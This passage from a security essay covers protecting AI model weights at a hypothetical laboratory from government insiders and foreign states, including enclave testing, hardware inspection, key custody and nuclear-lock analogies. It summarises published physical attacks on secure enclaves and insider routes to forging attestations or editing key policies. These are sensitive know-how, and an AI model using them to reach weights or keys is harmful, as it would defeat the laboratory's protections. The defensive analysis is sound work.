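It is hard to say whether enclaves make the laboratory safer overall. They keep out the government analyst and also a foreign hacker who has taken over the host, which may be the most likely way for a state to reach the weights. But the laboratory then depends much more on a small amount of software having no serious flaws. That seems worthwhile for an inference server, which does one job and rarely changes, but would be less so for research machines, where staff try out new code every day.

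### Testing the enclave

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* gives the laboratory a good starting list of tests. Testers try to start an unapproved image, change the settings of an approved one, run the accelerator without its protection, log in remotely, and copy the virtual machine's memory from the host. None of these attempts should give them the key or any readable data. They also disable the key and confirm that the service does not start with an old copy. The tests should use a worthless model and a sample key.

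The first test on NVIDIA's list passes when an approved virtual machine attests and receives the key. For the invented laboratory, this result would be a failure if a government analyst had started the machine without anyone else's approval. Testers should therefore repeat the test with the accounts of the server analyst and the incident responder, both of whom should be refused.

The laboratory needs further tests because NVIDIA did not design its system to prevent use by its operators. A tester with the gateway administrator's rights should send the model a request. Another tester should add a name to the list of callers and restart the machine, then try again with an old copy of the list. Someone should also try to start every retired version of the image, including those the laboratory believes it has removed from the approved list.

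Finally, two teams should build the current image on separate machines from the same source code, and compare the fingerprints of both builds with the one the key management system accepts. If the three do not all match, the laboratory does not know exactly what software is handling its weights and should not rely on the other test results until it finds out why.

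## Inspecting and handling the hardware

An enclave protects the weights only if the chips and circuit boards are what the laboratory thinks they are. A foreign intelligence service that cannot get into the isolated network might tamper with the servers before they arrive, by swapping a part, adding a device or altering the firmware. The hardware inspector looks for such changes. Attestation cannot replace this inspection because it measures software, so a machine with an extra circuit board could still pass.

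For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to keep an inventory of critical components, buy from approved manufacturers, and test parts for counterfeits and signs of tampering. An intelligence agency could do some of this better than a company, since it may know which suppliers foreign services have targeted. It may also have experience tampering with hardware itself. A 2010 NSA document leaked by Snowden describes agency staff intercepting servers and routers on their way to foreign customers, installing surveillance tools and resealing the boxes. This experience makes the NSA well qualified to inspect deliveries, but it is also a reason not to leave its inspectors alone with the hardware.

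### What hands-on access adds

A person with physical access to a server can attach a device to the wiring between the chips, where the laboratory's monitoring software may not detect it. They can also replace the machine with another, or bypass bandwidth limits by carrying out a disk.

With the right equipment, staff may even be able to read a chip directly. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that attackers can read out a chip's logic and memory with ion beams and optical probes, which engineers use to find faults. The same tools would help an honest inspector, so an agency that is good at inspecting chips is probably also good at getting secrets out of them.

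### Attacks on enclaves since 2025

Four recent demonstrations have made it a much weaker argument that physical attacks on enclaves are too expensive and delicate for a laboratory to worry about. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. SGX and TDX are Intel's enclave technologies, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. DDR5 is the type of memory in current servers, and DDR4 is its predecessor.

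| Demonstration | Cost | Access needed | Products affected | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Data in protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Access to the server | SGX with DDR4 | The key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Access to the server, and control of its kernel | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Attestation keys on Intel; a program's secret keys on AMD |
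| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | One brief visit, and control of the server's software | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | On TDX, protected memory and forged attestations |

KU Leuven in Belgium announced Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed the second attack, WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). Mostly the same team then produced TEE.fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts and that the results affect nearly all the server enclaves then on sale. The attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

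TEE.fail matters most for AI because the stolen keys let the researchers defeat attestation. They could sign an attestation for a machine with no protection at all. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check with a report from a different computer, and so ran work that appeared to be protected but was not. They did not have to break the accelerator, because NVIDIA's protection relies on the enclave in the main processor.

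*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) went further, showing that an attacker on Intel's TDX could get their own virtual machine, with any back door they liked, to attest as a trusted one. Intel's stronger memory protection mode would stop the attacker from reading other people's virtual machines but not from forging this attestation.

In the invented laboratory, the forgery would pass the key management system's main check, because the fingerprint would be correct and the server would be one of the laboratory's own. Checking that the chip belongs to the laboratory would not help either. The remaining barrier would be the employee who approves each start, if that employee asks why this server is starting.

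TEE.fail and DDRop both require physical access to the server and control of its software. An inspector with no login has only the physical access, but a server analyst with administrator rights has control of the software, and both take orders from the same agency. Limiting the analyst's rights therefore also helps defend against the inspector, though only partly, because a person at the machine may be able to take control of its software too.

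Attackers can extract some enclave secrets without physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attack extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation signing key. A laboratory should probably not use that generation for its weights.

### Why manufacturers exclude physical attacks

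Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack did not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it.

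The exclusion comes partly from an engineering choice. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers had stronger memory protection but covered only 512 megabytes. Intel accepted weaker encryption in its server chips so that they could protect up to 1 terabyte, the size of the hypothetical laboratory's model. The manufacturers also expect whoever runs the data centre to guard the building, because they can't control who enters. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) thinks it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

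This position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company and trusts the company's guards, but it is much less helpful to a laboratory that wants protection from someone it has let in. The manufacturers have never claimed that an enclave would stop a person in the inspector's position, so the laboratory cannot use their documentation to justify the grade "blocked".

If an inspector can be alone with a server that holds the key to the weights, copying is "detectable" at best, and only if a camera or seal would reveal it. Otherwise, it is just "forbidden".

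All four attacks are research demonstrations, and an escorted inspector would have much less freedom than a researcher with a server on the bench. But an agency can practise beforehand on identical servers, and it would not have to invent much because the DDRop designs are published.

### Inspecting machines before they hold anything

The most effective remedy is also fairly cheap. A new server contains no weights and no keys, so an inspector who takes it apart can learn nothing about the model. The laboratory can therefore put the inspection first, in this order:

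1. New machines go to a receiving room with no connection to the laboratory's network. The inspector examines them there, with a laboratory technician present.
2. The laboratory picks some of the inspected parts at random and sends them for destructive tests.
3. Its staff reinstall the firmware from their own copies, seal the machine, and choose at random where in the data centre it will go.
4. They record the processor's identity and issue a certificate for it.
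5. Only then can the machine attest and receive a key.

The inspector might add a device instead of finding one, so the laboratory handles the later steps. Because placement is random, an agency with a device in one machine could not know whether that machine would ever run the model.

A server that needs repair goes through the same process in reverse. Laboratory staff switch it off, cancel its certificate, wipe its storage and remove any disk that held a key. The inspector sees it only after that, and it returns to service as a new server would. Sakurai's design lets an organisation cancel a machine's certificate without waiting for the chip manufacturer. Sakurai also suggests resetting the information in a processor that someone could later use to forge attestations. Checking the certificate takes about 5 milliseconds, so skipping the check would save little time.

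Re-attesting a machine after a repair is necessary but provides little assurance on its own, because DDRop can forge the result. The laboratory also needs someone to look inside the machine.

The main drawback of this arrangement is that the inspector never examines a live server, and a foreign implant might do nothing until the machine starts real work. The laboratory could deal with this by taking servers out of use in rotation. With 200 servers and one inspection a year for each, it would take about four out of service each week.

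### Escorts, seals and destructive tests

The SL5 draft already requires two people in the secure area and an escort for anyone without the highest tier of vetting. When an inspector is there, one of the two must be someone the government cannot command, for the same reasons as in every other role. That person should also be a hardware technician, because an escort without technical training could watch an inspector swap a memory module and think it was part of the job.

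The rule also has to apply at the rack, where the NSA's version fell short. An attack that takes three minutes can be carried out while an escort is away answering the phone.

Better still, the technician could do all the handling while the inspector watches, points to things and asks questions. Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Gekker and colleagues mention that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two or more inspectors full-time at every operating American reactor. The inspectors can go almost anywhere and look at almost anything, but the company's own staff run the reactor.

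A tamper-evident case shows that someone has opened a machine but does not stop them. Its value depends on the seal and the person who checks it. An agency that can reseal a shipping box could probably copy a printed sticker, so the laboratory should make its own seals with random patterns. Its staff should photograph each seal and later compare the seal with the photograph, which the inspector should not be allowed to keep.

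Destructive tests involve cutting a part open and comparing it with the design. They can find tampering that affects many parts but are poor at finding tampering that affects one. Suppose the laboratory buys 2,000 memory modules and destroys 100 of them. If 20 modules contain an implant, the laboratory has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one module does, the chance is 5 per cent. A state that wants the weights may need only one good implant, so this test mainly deters attempts to tamper with whole shipments.

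An agency's laboratory may be the best place to test parts for implants, but it should receive only parts that have never held a secret, because the equipment that finds implants could also read keys stored in the parts.

### Hardware that resists tampering

With all these measures, an inspector can copy the weights only if a laboratory employee helps or isn't paying attention. The measures would reach "blocked" only if the hardware itself could protect the weights from someone handling it.

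Such hardware exists on a small scale. AMD announced in November 2026 that some of its embedded processors would have a protective layer over the back of the chip and would not start if anyone removed it. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* puts production in the first half of 2028. The chips are meant for uses such as defence and industrial equipment, and the announcement does not cover the accelerators that run large models.

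*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an enclosure that destroys an accelerator if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart were studying how rival countries might check each other's data centres, a similar problem because the inspector there may also be an adversary. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also doubted that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. A false alarm would destroy an expensive accelerator, so the laboratory would need to allow for accidents.

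Thiergart and colleagues also suggest having the accelerator decrypt the weights itself. The weights would then never be readable in the server's main memory, which all four attacks target. Accelerator memory is harder to reach because it usually sits in the same package as the chip. But the manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks covers accelerators too.

### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues' agenda goes furthest by proposing a secure weight module, a device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant case. Experts ranked it the eighth most important priority in AI security.

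An enclave depends on dozens of components, including firmware, drivers and the processor's own security features, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. A dedicated inference module would have no operating system, hypervisor or general-purpose instructions, and its hardware would perform only the operations needed for inference. The laboratory could write the weights to the module's memory only once, and fixed pathways would keep them out of the area for inputs and answers. A separate monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything unexpected. Because the module would be simpler than an ordinary accelerator, engineers might be able to prove some of its security properties mathematically.

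Banks and certificate authorities already keep encryption keys in tamper-resistant boxes of this kind, called hardware security modules, but those do fairly simple cryptography. A secure weight module would have to hold a full AI accelerator and run at close to normal speed; the agenda suggests a slowdown of less than 10 per cent. The invented laboratory's model needs at least four current accelerators, so it would need either several modules with protected links between them or one case around a whole server.

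Gekker and colleagues quote leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against state-level attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. The existing American standard, FIPS 140-3, was not designed for such attackers. Gekker and colleagues say the complete module is probably several years from production, which might be too late for the SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029.

Several problems remain besides tamper resistance. Nobody has yet designed an inference interface that provably limits how much a model's answers reveal about its weights. Cryptographers spent decades doing the equivalent for hardware security modules. The laboratory would also need a way to update the device without creating an opening for attackers, and someone must decide who generates and holds its keys.

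The module would also not stop anyone from using the model, because its purpose is to answer requests. Gekker and colleagues call distillation, or training another model on those answers, an open problem for many uses. A thief might find a stolen module a convenient way to run the model elsewhere, since they could query it without extracting the weights. To prevent that, the module would have to check who is asking and refuse to start without the laboratory's permission. The module would make copying the weights much harder for the inspector, but other controls would have to limit querying.

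### The chip manufacturers' root keys

The key management system trusts an attestation because the manufacturer's root key certifies the key that signed it. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer also knows either that signing key or the secret used to derive it. In a version of its system that AMD offers to cloud companies, the key comes from a seed that AMD manages. An agency that could get a manufacturer's help, by a legal order or a quiet request, could therefore make an ordinary computer appear to be a genuine enclave. It could also ask the manufacturer to sign altered firmware, which the processor would accept.

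An inspector could not detect an attestation forged by the manufacturer, because the hardware would be genuine, and the forgery would also be hard for outsiders to detect. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) says it may be safe to assume that manufacturers would not attack all their own enclaves indiscriminately, but that the risk from them "cannot be completely ignored". Forging an attestation for one laboratory would be a far smaller step and far less likely to be discovered, though a manufacturer would risk its foreign sales if it were.

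Recording each chip's identity protects less against the manufacturer than against other forgers, because the manufacturer could issue a certificate for a new key under the identity of a chip on the laboratory's list. The laboratory can make this harder by keeping the list secret.

If the design required attestations from two manufacturers, say AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the accelerator, an agency would need both. But TEE.fail passed NVIDIA's check with a report from another computer, so the design would also have to tie the two reports to the same machine, which is difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of seven tested ways to tie an attestation to a network connection stopped an attacker from redirecting the connection to another machine. The weakness affected Meta's AI service for WhatsApp,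 among others.

The network probably offers the best protection against a forged attestation, which is useful only if it reaches the key management system. In the SL5 design, that system sits on a network with no outside connection, so somebody would have to plug in the false server inside the building. The inspector should therefore not be allowed to connect a machine to that network, and two laboratory employees should have to approve each new connection. Requiring an employee to approve each release of the key also works, even if the attestation is forged.

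Under these rules, a government that controls a chip manufacturer still needs a person from the laboratory. Without the rules, attestation keeps out a foreign hacker but may not keep out the agency, so the laboratory should not grade any ability "blocked" because of attestation alone.

Gekker and colleagues write that key management in enclaves defaults to the hardware manufacturer, and that a secure weight module may need a different arrangement. The laboratory could avoid some of its dependence on the manufacturer by generating the module's root key itself when the device arrives, but it would still have to trust whoever made the chip.

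### Testing the inspector's access

The testers can reuse the decoy server, this time with a sample key. One of them takes the inspector's badge, tools and ordinary work schedule, and tries to get time alone with the server after it has received the key. The testers time how long that person goes unobserved. If it is three minutes or more, the laboratory should not grade copying any higher than "detectable".

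Another tester fits a harmless dummy part with a serial number to a machine during an inspection. The laboratory passes only if its staff find the part before the machine receives a key. Testers should also plant a dummy part in a delivery before it reaches the inspector, to see whether the inspector finds it. The two results are useful together because an inspector who misses planted parts gives the laboratory little benefit to justify the risk of letting them handle its machines.

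The testers should also try to replace a seal with their best imitation, leave with a used disk, and return a repaired machine to service without wiping it. Each attempt should fail at a specific step that a laboratory employee can identify.

Finally, a tester connects a genuine server of the right hardware model that is not on the laboratory's list, and requests the key. The tester repeats this with a server whose certificate the laboratory has cancelled. To simulate help from the manufacturer, the laboratory sets its test key management system to accept a false attestation, and the tester tries again. The request should still fail because no employee has approved it.

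## Holding the decryption keys

If a laboratory employee has to approve every release of the key to the weights, even a perfectly forged attestation is not enough to obtain it. The laboratory then depends heavily on the key management system and the people who control it. In the invented laboratory, one of them is a government key custodian, who approves or refuses each request for the key. This person could end up with more power over the model than the server analyst and the hardware inspector together, without ever touching a server.

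### One key inside another

Engineers usually encrypt large files, such as model weights, with envelope encryption. They encrypt the weights with a random data key, then encrypt the data key with a second key, called the wrapping key. The wrapping key stays inside the key management system. The laboratory can keep the encrypted data key in ordinary storage beside the encrypted weights, because nobody can use it without the wrapping key.

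When a server starts, it sends the wrapped data key along with its attestation. The key management system unwraps the data key and returns it in a form that only that server's enclave can open. The system handles 32 bytes per request instead of a terabyte, which is the main reason for having two keys.

Engineers can also tie the data key to one chip. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips in small devices, the developer encrypts the data key and a fingerprint of the approved program with that chip's public key. The matching private key is stored in fuses inside the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it, so a copy of the files cannot be decrypted on any other machine. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that handle the weights to have similar key storage that the surrounding server cannot read.

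A good key management system never hands out its wrapping keys. It accepts a few kinds of request, such as "decrypt this", and checks each one against a policy that lists who may ask for what. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a thief then needs only permission in the policy, not the key itself.

Encryption therefore moves the problem to the key management system. *CryptoTensors* (2025), an encrypted file format for models, assumes that the service holding the keys is trustworthy and leaves its protection out of scope. That is reasonable for a file format, but a laboratory has to decide where to put the service and who will run it.

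### Where the key management system sits

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three possible places. Each gives power to different people.

| Place | Main advantage | Who gains power over the key |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's key service | Ready-made, and some versions can check enclaves | The cloud company, and anyone who takes over the laboratory's cloud account |
| The laboratory's own machine | No outside company involved | The machine's administrators, and whoever wrote its software |
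| Inside the enclave that runs the model | The key never leaves protected memory | Whoever approves the enclave's software, and the chip manufacturer |

The cloud service is the most convenient, but the cloud company runs the machines and could bypass the policy that sets who can use a key. Customers who delete the only user a key's policy allows have to ask AWS to restore access, so AWS must have some way to change who controls a key. A government that wanted the weights could also send a legal order to the cloud company instead of the laboratory, and the laboratory might never hear about it.

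Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a laboratory can eliminate the risk of an intruder editing the policy by running the key service on its own machine. This claim seems too strong, because that machine has administrators too. The laboratory also has to write software that checks attestations correctly, and a mistake could release the key to an ordinary computer.

RAND's SL4 and SL5 measures call for a key that an enclave generates and keeps, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic read as effectively requiring the last option. However, some enclaves have nowhere to store a key permanently. The laboratory could leave an enclave running all the time with the key in its memory, but then a power cut could destroy the only key. It would therefore need a backup that someone would have to hold.

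The invented laboratory could sensibly combine the last two options. It would run the key service on a separate machine from the inference servers, inside an enclave whose software it shares with a few outside reviewers. It would then have to decide who can change the policy and who holds the backup.

### Why editing the policy amounts to decrypting

AWS's standard key policy lets key administrators manage a key but not decrypt anything with it. AWS warns that administrators can change the policy to give themselves permission to decrypt, so this separation may not be enough for a government custodian. People who can change a key's tags or aliases, which are labels, may also be able to control access to it.

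Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise conclude that anyone who can edit the decryption policy for model weights can decrypt them. They describe an intruder who takes over a laboratory's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and looks up which key protects them. The intruder then adds their own name to that key's policy and decrypts the weights without having to break the encryption.

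Suppose the custodian in the invented laboratory also maintains the list of approved enclave images, because the job already requires knowing which images are approved. The custodian could add the fingerprint of a program that writes the weights to a disk, a colleague could run that program on a spare server, and the custodian could then delete the fingerprint. The laboratory's records would show two changes to a list that changes regularly.

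A designer has to treat several other rights as editing rights too:

- reducing the number of people who must approve a release
- appointing a new administrator
- restoring an old backup of the settings
- updating the key management system's software

The laboratory should require at least as many approvals for any of these as for releasing the key. It could also impose a two-day delay on changes that add access, notify every custodian during the delay, and let changes that remove access take effect immediately. An incident responder could then cut off a compromised server in seconds, but nobody could add a server without the custodians being notified.

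Under these rules, a custodian who can only approve or refuse requests needs a second party for loading and granting. A custodian who can edit the policy alone rates "detectable" at best on all four abilities, regardless of the rest of the design.

### Helping without the right to decrypt

An agency can help protect the keys without controlling them, for example by checking the records of key use. The system releases the key only about 200 times a month, so an official can compare the list of releases with the maintenance schedule line by line. Any release with no matching repair is worth investigating. The official needs a copy of the list, including every policy change, but does not need an account on the key management system.

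Testing key hardware is probably what an agency does best. The laboratory can buy a few extra units of the device it uses, put sample keys in them and let the agency attack them at its own site. The agency should never receive a unit that has held a real key.

Agencies can also offer network encryptors that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the commercial one. Thiergart and colleagues note that government contractors can get these, and that they might be preferable if the government cooperates. A laboratory that accepted them would need to know who generates their keys. It can also protect itself against a flawed random number generator by combining the output of two manufacturers' devices, so that someone would have to predict both to guess a key.

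An agency could advise on replacing keys regularly (rotation). Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against using one key for too many copies of a model, or for so much data that the cipher becomes weaker, which is easy to do with files this large. They also mention that thieves could steal encrypted weights now and keep them until they can decrypt them. An intelligence agency may know better than anyone how long that is likely to take.

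Replacing the wrapping key takes a moment, because the system only has to rewrap 32 bytes. But it doesn't protect the weights from someone who has already copied the old files and later gets the old wrapping key. The laboratory also has to encrypt the weights again with a new data key, delete the old files and destroy every copy of the old wrapping key.

The laboratory has a less obvious reason to count an official's approval toward releasing a key. The official could instead read each request and object, leaving a laboratory employee to decide how to respond. The best reason to give the government more control than this is that it might guard part of a key better than a private company could.

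### Splitting a key among five custodians

The laboratory can give the government part of a key that does not work on its own. In a threshold scheme, *n* people hold shares of a key, and any *m* of them together can use it. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing, which relies on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The laboratory picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and makes the curve

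f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

Each custodian gets one point on the curve. The five shares are f(1) = 12, f(2) = 21, f(3) = 34, f(4) = 51 and f(5) = 72. The key is the value at x = 0. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can calculate it as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7, and any other three can use a similar formula. Real schemes use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Two custodians then learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve that fits both of their shares.

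Splitting the key into shares is stronger than using software that counts approvals. An administrator might be able to change the software's required number from three to one, but couldn't supply the missing shares by changing a setting. The whole key still exists when someone creates the shares and when three custodians combine them, so both steps should happen inside an enclave. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that works this way for users' encrypted requests. Several key servers each hold a share and release it only to an enclave that passes attestation, and the enclave assembles the key in its temporary memory. The same method would work for the wrapping key.

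Requiring three people to act every time a server starts would be tiresome, so the laboratory could use the threshold scheme only for rarer tasks, such as approving a new enclave image, changing the policy or restoring the backup key.

Suppose any *m* of *n* key shares can decrypt the weights, and the government holds *g* of them. The government cannot decrypt the weights alone if *g* is at most *m* − 1. It cannot block the laboratory from decrypting them if the other custodians hold at least *m* shares, so *g* must also be at most *n* − *m*. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the government could therefore hold up to two shares without being able to decrypt the weights alone or block the laboratory.

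But the government may not have to act alone. Suppose that each other custodian would cooperate improperly with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The government needs *m* − *g* of the *n* − *g* others, so the chance that it can unlock is

P = Σ C(n − g, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵍ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m − g to n − g

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from a. With *p* at 5 per cent, the 3-of-5 scheme gives these results:

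| Shares the government holds | Other custodians it needs | Chance that it can unlock | Can the others unlock without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 0.12 per cent | Yes, with two to spare |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1.4 per cent | Yes, with one to spare |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 14 per cent | Only if all three take part |

Both formal limits allow the government to hold two shares, but the second share makes it about ten times as likely to be able to unlock the weights. The second share also makes a government refusal more serious. If each of the other custodians is unreachable 5 per cent of the time, a government that holds two shares and refuses to cooperate has a 14 per cent chance of stopping the laboratory from unlocking the weights on any given day.

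Giving the government even one share looks like a bad trade on these figures. Suppose a foreign state has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting each private custodian but only a 1 per cent chance of corrupting a government one. Giving the government one share then lowers the foreign state's chance of getting three shares from 0.12 to 0.06 per cent, but raises the government's own chance from 0.12 to 1.4 per cent. The trade makes sense only for someone who thinks a foreign state getting three shares is more than 20 times as bad as the government getting them, or more than 20 times as likely to be attempted. Some people think so, and they may be right about the strongest models.

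These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how often key custodians cooperate improperly. The weakest part is the assumption that custodians act independently. A legal order served on all of them at once would give them the same reason to cooperate, much as a shared chain of command does for officials. If there were a 2 per cent chance of an order that everybody obeyed, the government's chance of obtaining the key while holding no shares would rise from 0.12 per cent to about 2.1 per cent, and a 5-of-5 scheme would barely reduce it.

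### Permissive action links

The American government faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when it stationed its own nuclear weapons with allied forces. Those forces had to guard the weapons and be ready to deliver them, but were not supposed to be able to use them without permission.

In late 1960, members of a congressional committee toured nuclear storage sites in Europe with Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at Los Alamos, according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*. Agnew recalled that at one airbase, aircraft with foreign pilots stood ready to take off carrying American nuclear bombs, and the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a rifle. When asked what he would do if a pilot decided to leave, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

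President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, American and allied, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The devices became known as permissive action links. Some were electromechanical switches that needed a preset number before the weapon would work, and others were combination locks over the socket for an arming plug. The memorandum came with a paper by Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, that listed four possible aims in order of difficulty:

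1. stopping a single deranged person
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis
4. making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force

Wiesner thought that the available locks could not fully achieve the last aim, because that would require the weapon to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Later designs came closer. Engineers buried the lock deep inside the weapon, and entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock made the weapon unusable until it went back to the factory.

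The forces resisted the locks for years, then accepted them partly because locks gave them more freedom to spread weapons safely among more bases. Similarly, a laboratory could let more helpers near its servers if none of them could get the key.

Wiesner also noted that commanders could leave the number at any level, even with the American officer guarding the weapon, and that control would then be no better than before. The most famous story about these locks concerns this weakness, but it is disputed.

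The US Department of Defense memo *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman missiles based in the United States. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, wrote that the missiles got a code but that the Air Force set it to eight zeros so it would not delay a launch. The military told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

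Blair (2015) replied with documents, including a 1973 technical manual according to which the code switches in the launch centre were set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". That could have been only a resting position, but Blair adds that the launch checklist had no step for entering any other number. The Strategic Air Command's history for 1977 describes removing the enable code from the launch centres that year, so that crews would have to receive it with the launch order. Blair's account seems better supported, although the Air Force has access to records that the public does not.

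Whoever is right about the zeros, the command's history confirms that until 1977 the crews had the code in the room with them, so the lock did little to stop a crew from launching on its own. The Air Force changed this because it wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty, which crews had already been doing against the rules, and it needed a real lock to make up for having only one person awake. In the invented laboratory, an emergency copy of the key in the custodian's safe would be equivalent to a code left on the panel.

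Missile crews today receive their codes from the NSA and Strategic Command, and the missileers in a launch control centre must also cast a launch vote, as Air Force Global Strike Command explains. The people who supply the codes therefore do not operate the missiles.

A model must be unlocked to be useful, unlike a nuclear weapon, which can deter an enemy while staying locked for its entire life. At any moment the hypothetical laboratory has 200 servers with decrypted weights in memory, and those copies can keep answering requests without a custodian's approval. A key lock protects the stored files and controls new copies, but it does not restrict requests to a model that is already running.

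A laboratory's encrypted weights are harder to unlock by guessing than a nuclear weapon locked with a permissive action link. These links used codes of 3 to 12 digits, and later versions also limited the number of guesses. A thief with the encrypted weights can guess as often as they like, but the data key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

Washington kept the codes for nuclear weapons held by its allies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody could use the model outside authorised environments unless an oversight body granted a key. This might help slow the release of dangerous models, but if the overseer were the same government whose use the laboratory wanted to prevent, that government could grant itself the key.

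### Apple and the FBI

A state that cannot break a lock can ask whoever controls it for help. After the December 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, investigators found an attacker's locked iPhone, and in February 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help open it. The order the FBI initially obtained relied on the All Writs Act of 1789. According to Just Security's *A Damning Exoneration*, it required Apple to write and authenticate a special version of the phone's operating system.

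The FBI could perhaps have written software that allowed unlimited guesses at the passcode, but it needed Apple to authenticate that software because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. The government did not ask Apple for the phone's encryption key, which Apple did not have.

Apple fought the order in public, but the FBI opened the phone with a technique from outside experts before the courts could settle the question (Fortune 2018). The FBI had told Congress and the court that it could not open the phone without Apple. The Justice Department's inspector general investigated those statements after a senior FBI official raised concerns (DOJ OIG 2018). The investigation found that nobody had hidden an existing method, but that the FBI had not tried every avenue. The head of one FBI unit knew that a contractor's technique was almost 90 per cent finished while the department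 was still insisting that only Apple could help. The senior official worried that some colleagues did not want a technical solution because they hoped to win in court.

At the invented laboratory, approving an enclave image plays the same role as Apple's signature. If a court ordered the laboratory to approve an image that answered the agency's requests and kept no log, the hardware would attest correctly, the fingerprint would be on the list, and the key management system would release the key. Splitting the wrapping key among five custodians would not help if the people who approved images could add a new one without them, so image approval has to go through the same custodians.

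The FBI's case differs from the laboratory's. The FBI had a warrant for one phone belonging to a dead man, while an agency running a model would want continuing use. The FBI also had to argue in open court, whereas an order connected with national security might be secret. The government has other ways to apply pressure too, such as the supply-chain designation it used against Anthropic.

No arrangement of keys can put a company beyond the law, and a company probably should not try to use one that way. An order that a judge approves and the company can contest differs from an analyst quietly using a login. A threshold scheme helps mainly because more people have to receive the order, and each of them could consult a lawyer or challenge it.

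### Custodians in other countries

An American court order has little direct force over someone who lives and works abroad. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a country whose courts can reach at most two custodians cannot use court orders to force the key to be unlocked or to prevent it from being unlocked. The laboratory could therefore choose two custodians in the United States, two in a second country and one in a third.

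This protects the key less than one would expect from the arithmetic. The foreign custodians could not be the company's own staff or a subsidiary, because an American court can order the parent company to act. The CLOUD Act of 2018 already requires American cloud and communications providers to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. Allied governments often help each other with legal requests, and two of them might agree on a joint order. The custodians would also become targets for foreign intelligence services in places where the laboratory cannot protect them.

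The US government would very likely object to a scheme in which three people outside the United States could together unlock a strategically important American model. The laboratory could reply that the shares are useless without the encrypted files and an enclave on one of its listed servers, all of which stay in its data centre. That seems unlikely to satisfy many officials, and export rules might forbid the arrangement. A more realistic version has one custodian abroad, but the government could then get the key unlocked by ordering the four American custodians to do it, unless the scheme requires all five shares. If it does, a single absence or refusal would stop the laboratory from unlocking the key.

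### A public record of key use

The laboratory could also record its key use in a public log like the one Apple keeps for its software. The key management system would add an entry each time it released the key or changed its policy. Each entry would give the time, the software's fingerprint and the number of approvals, none of which reveals anything about the weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses a similar method for safety tests. An enclave runs the test on a secret model and publishes a signed statement that ties the result to that model and test.

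The system must refuse to release the key until the entry is in the log. Otherwise someone who controlled the system could leave an entry out. With this rule, a secret order to approve a special image would produce a public fingerprint that the laboratory could not explain, and outsiders might ask about it even if staff were forbidden to answer.

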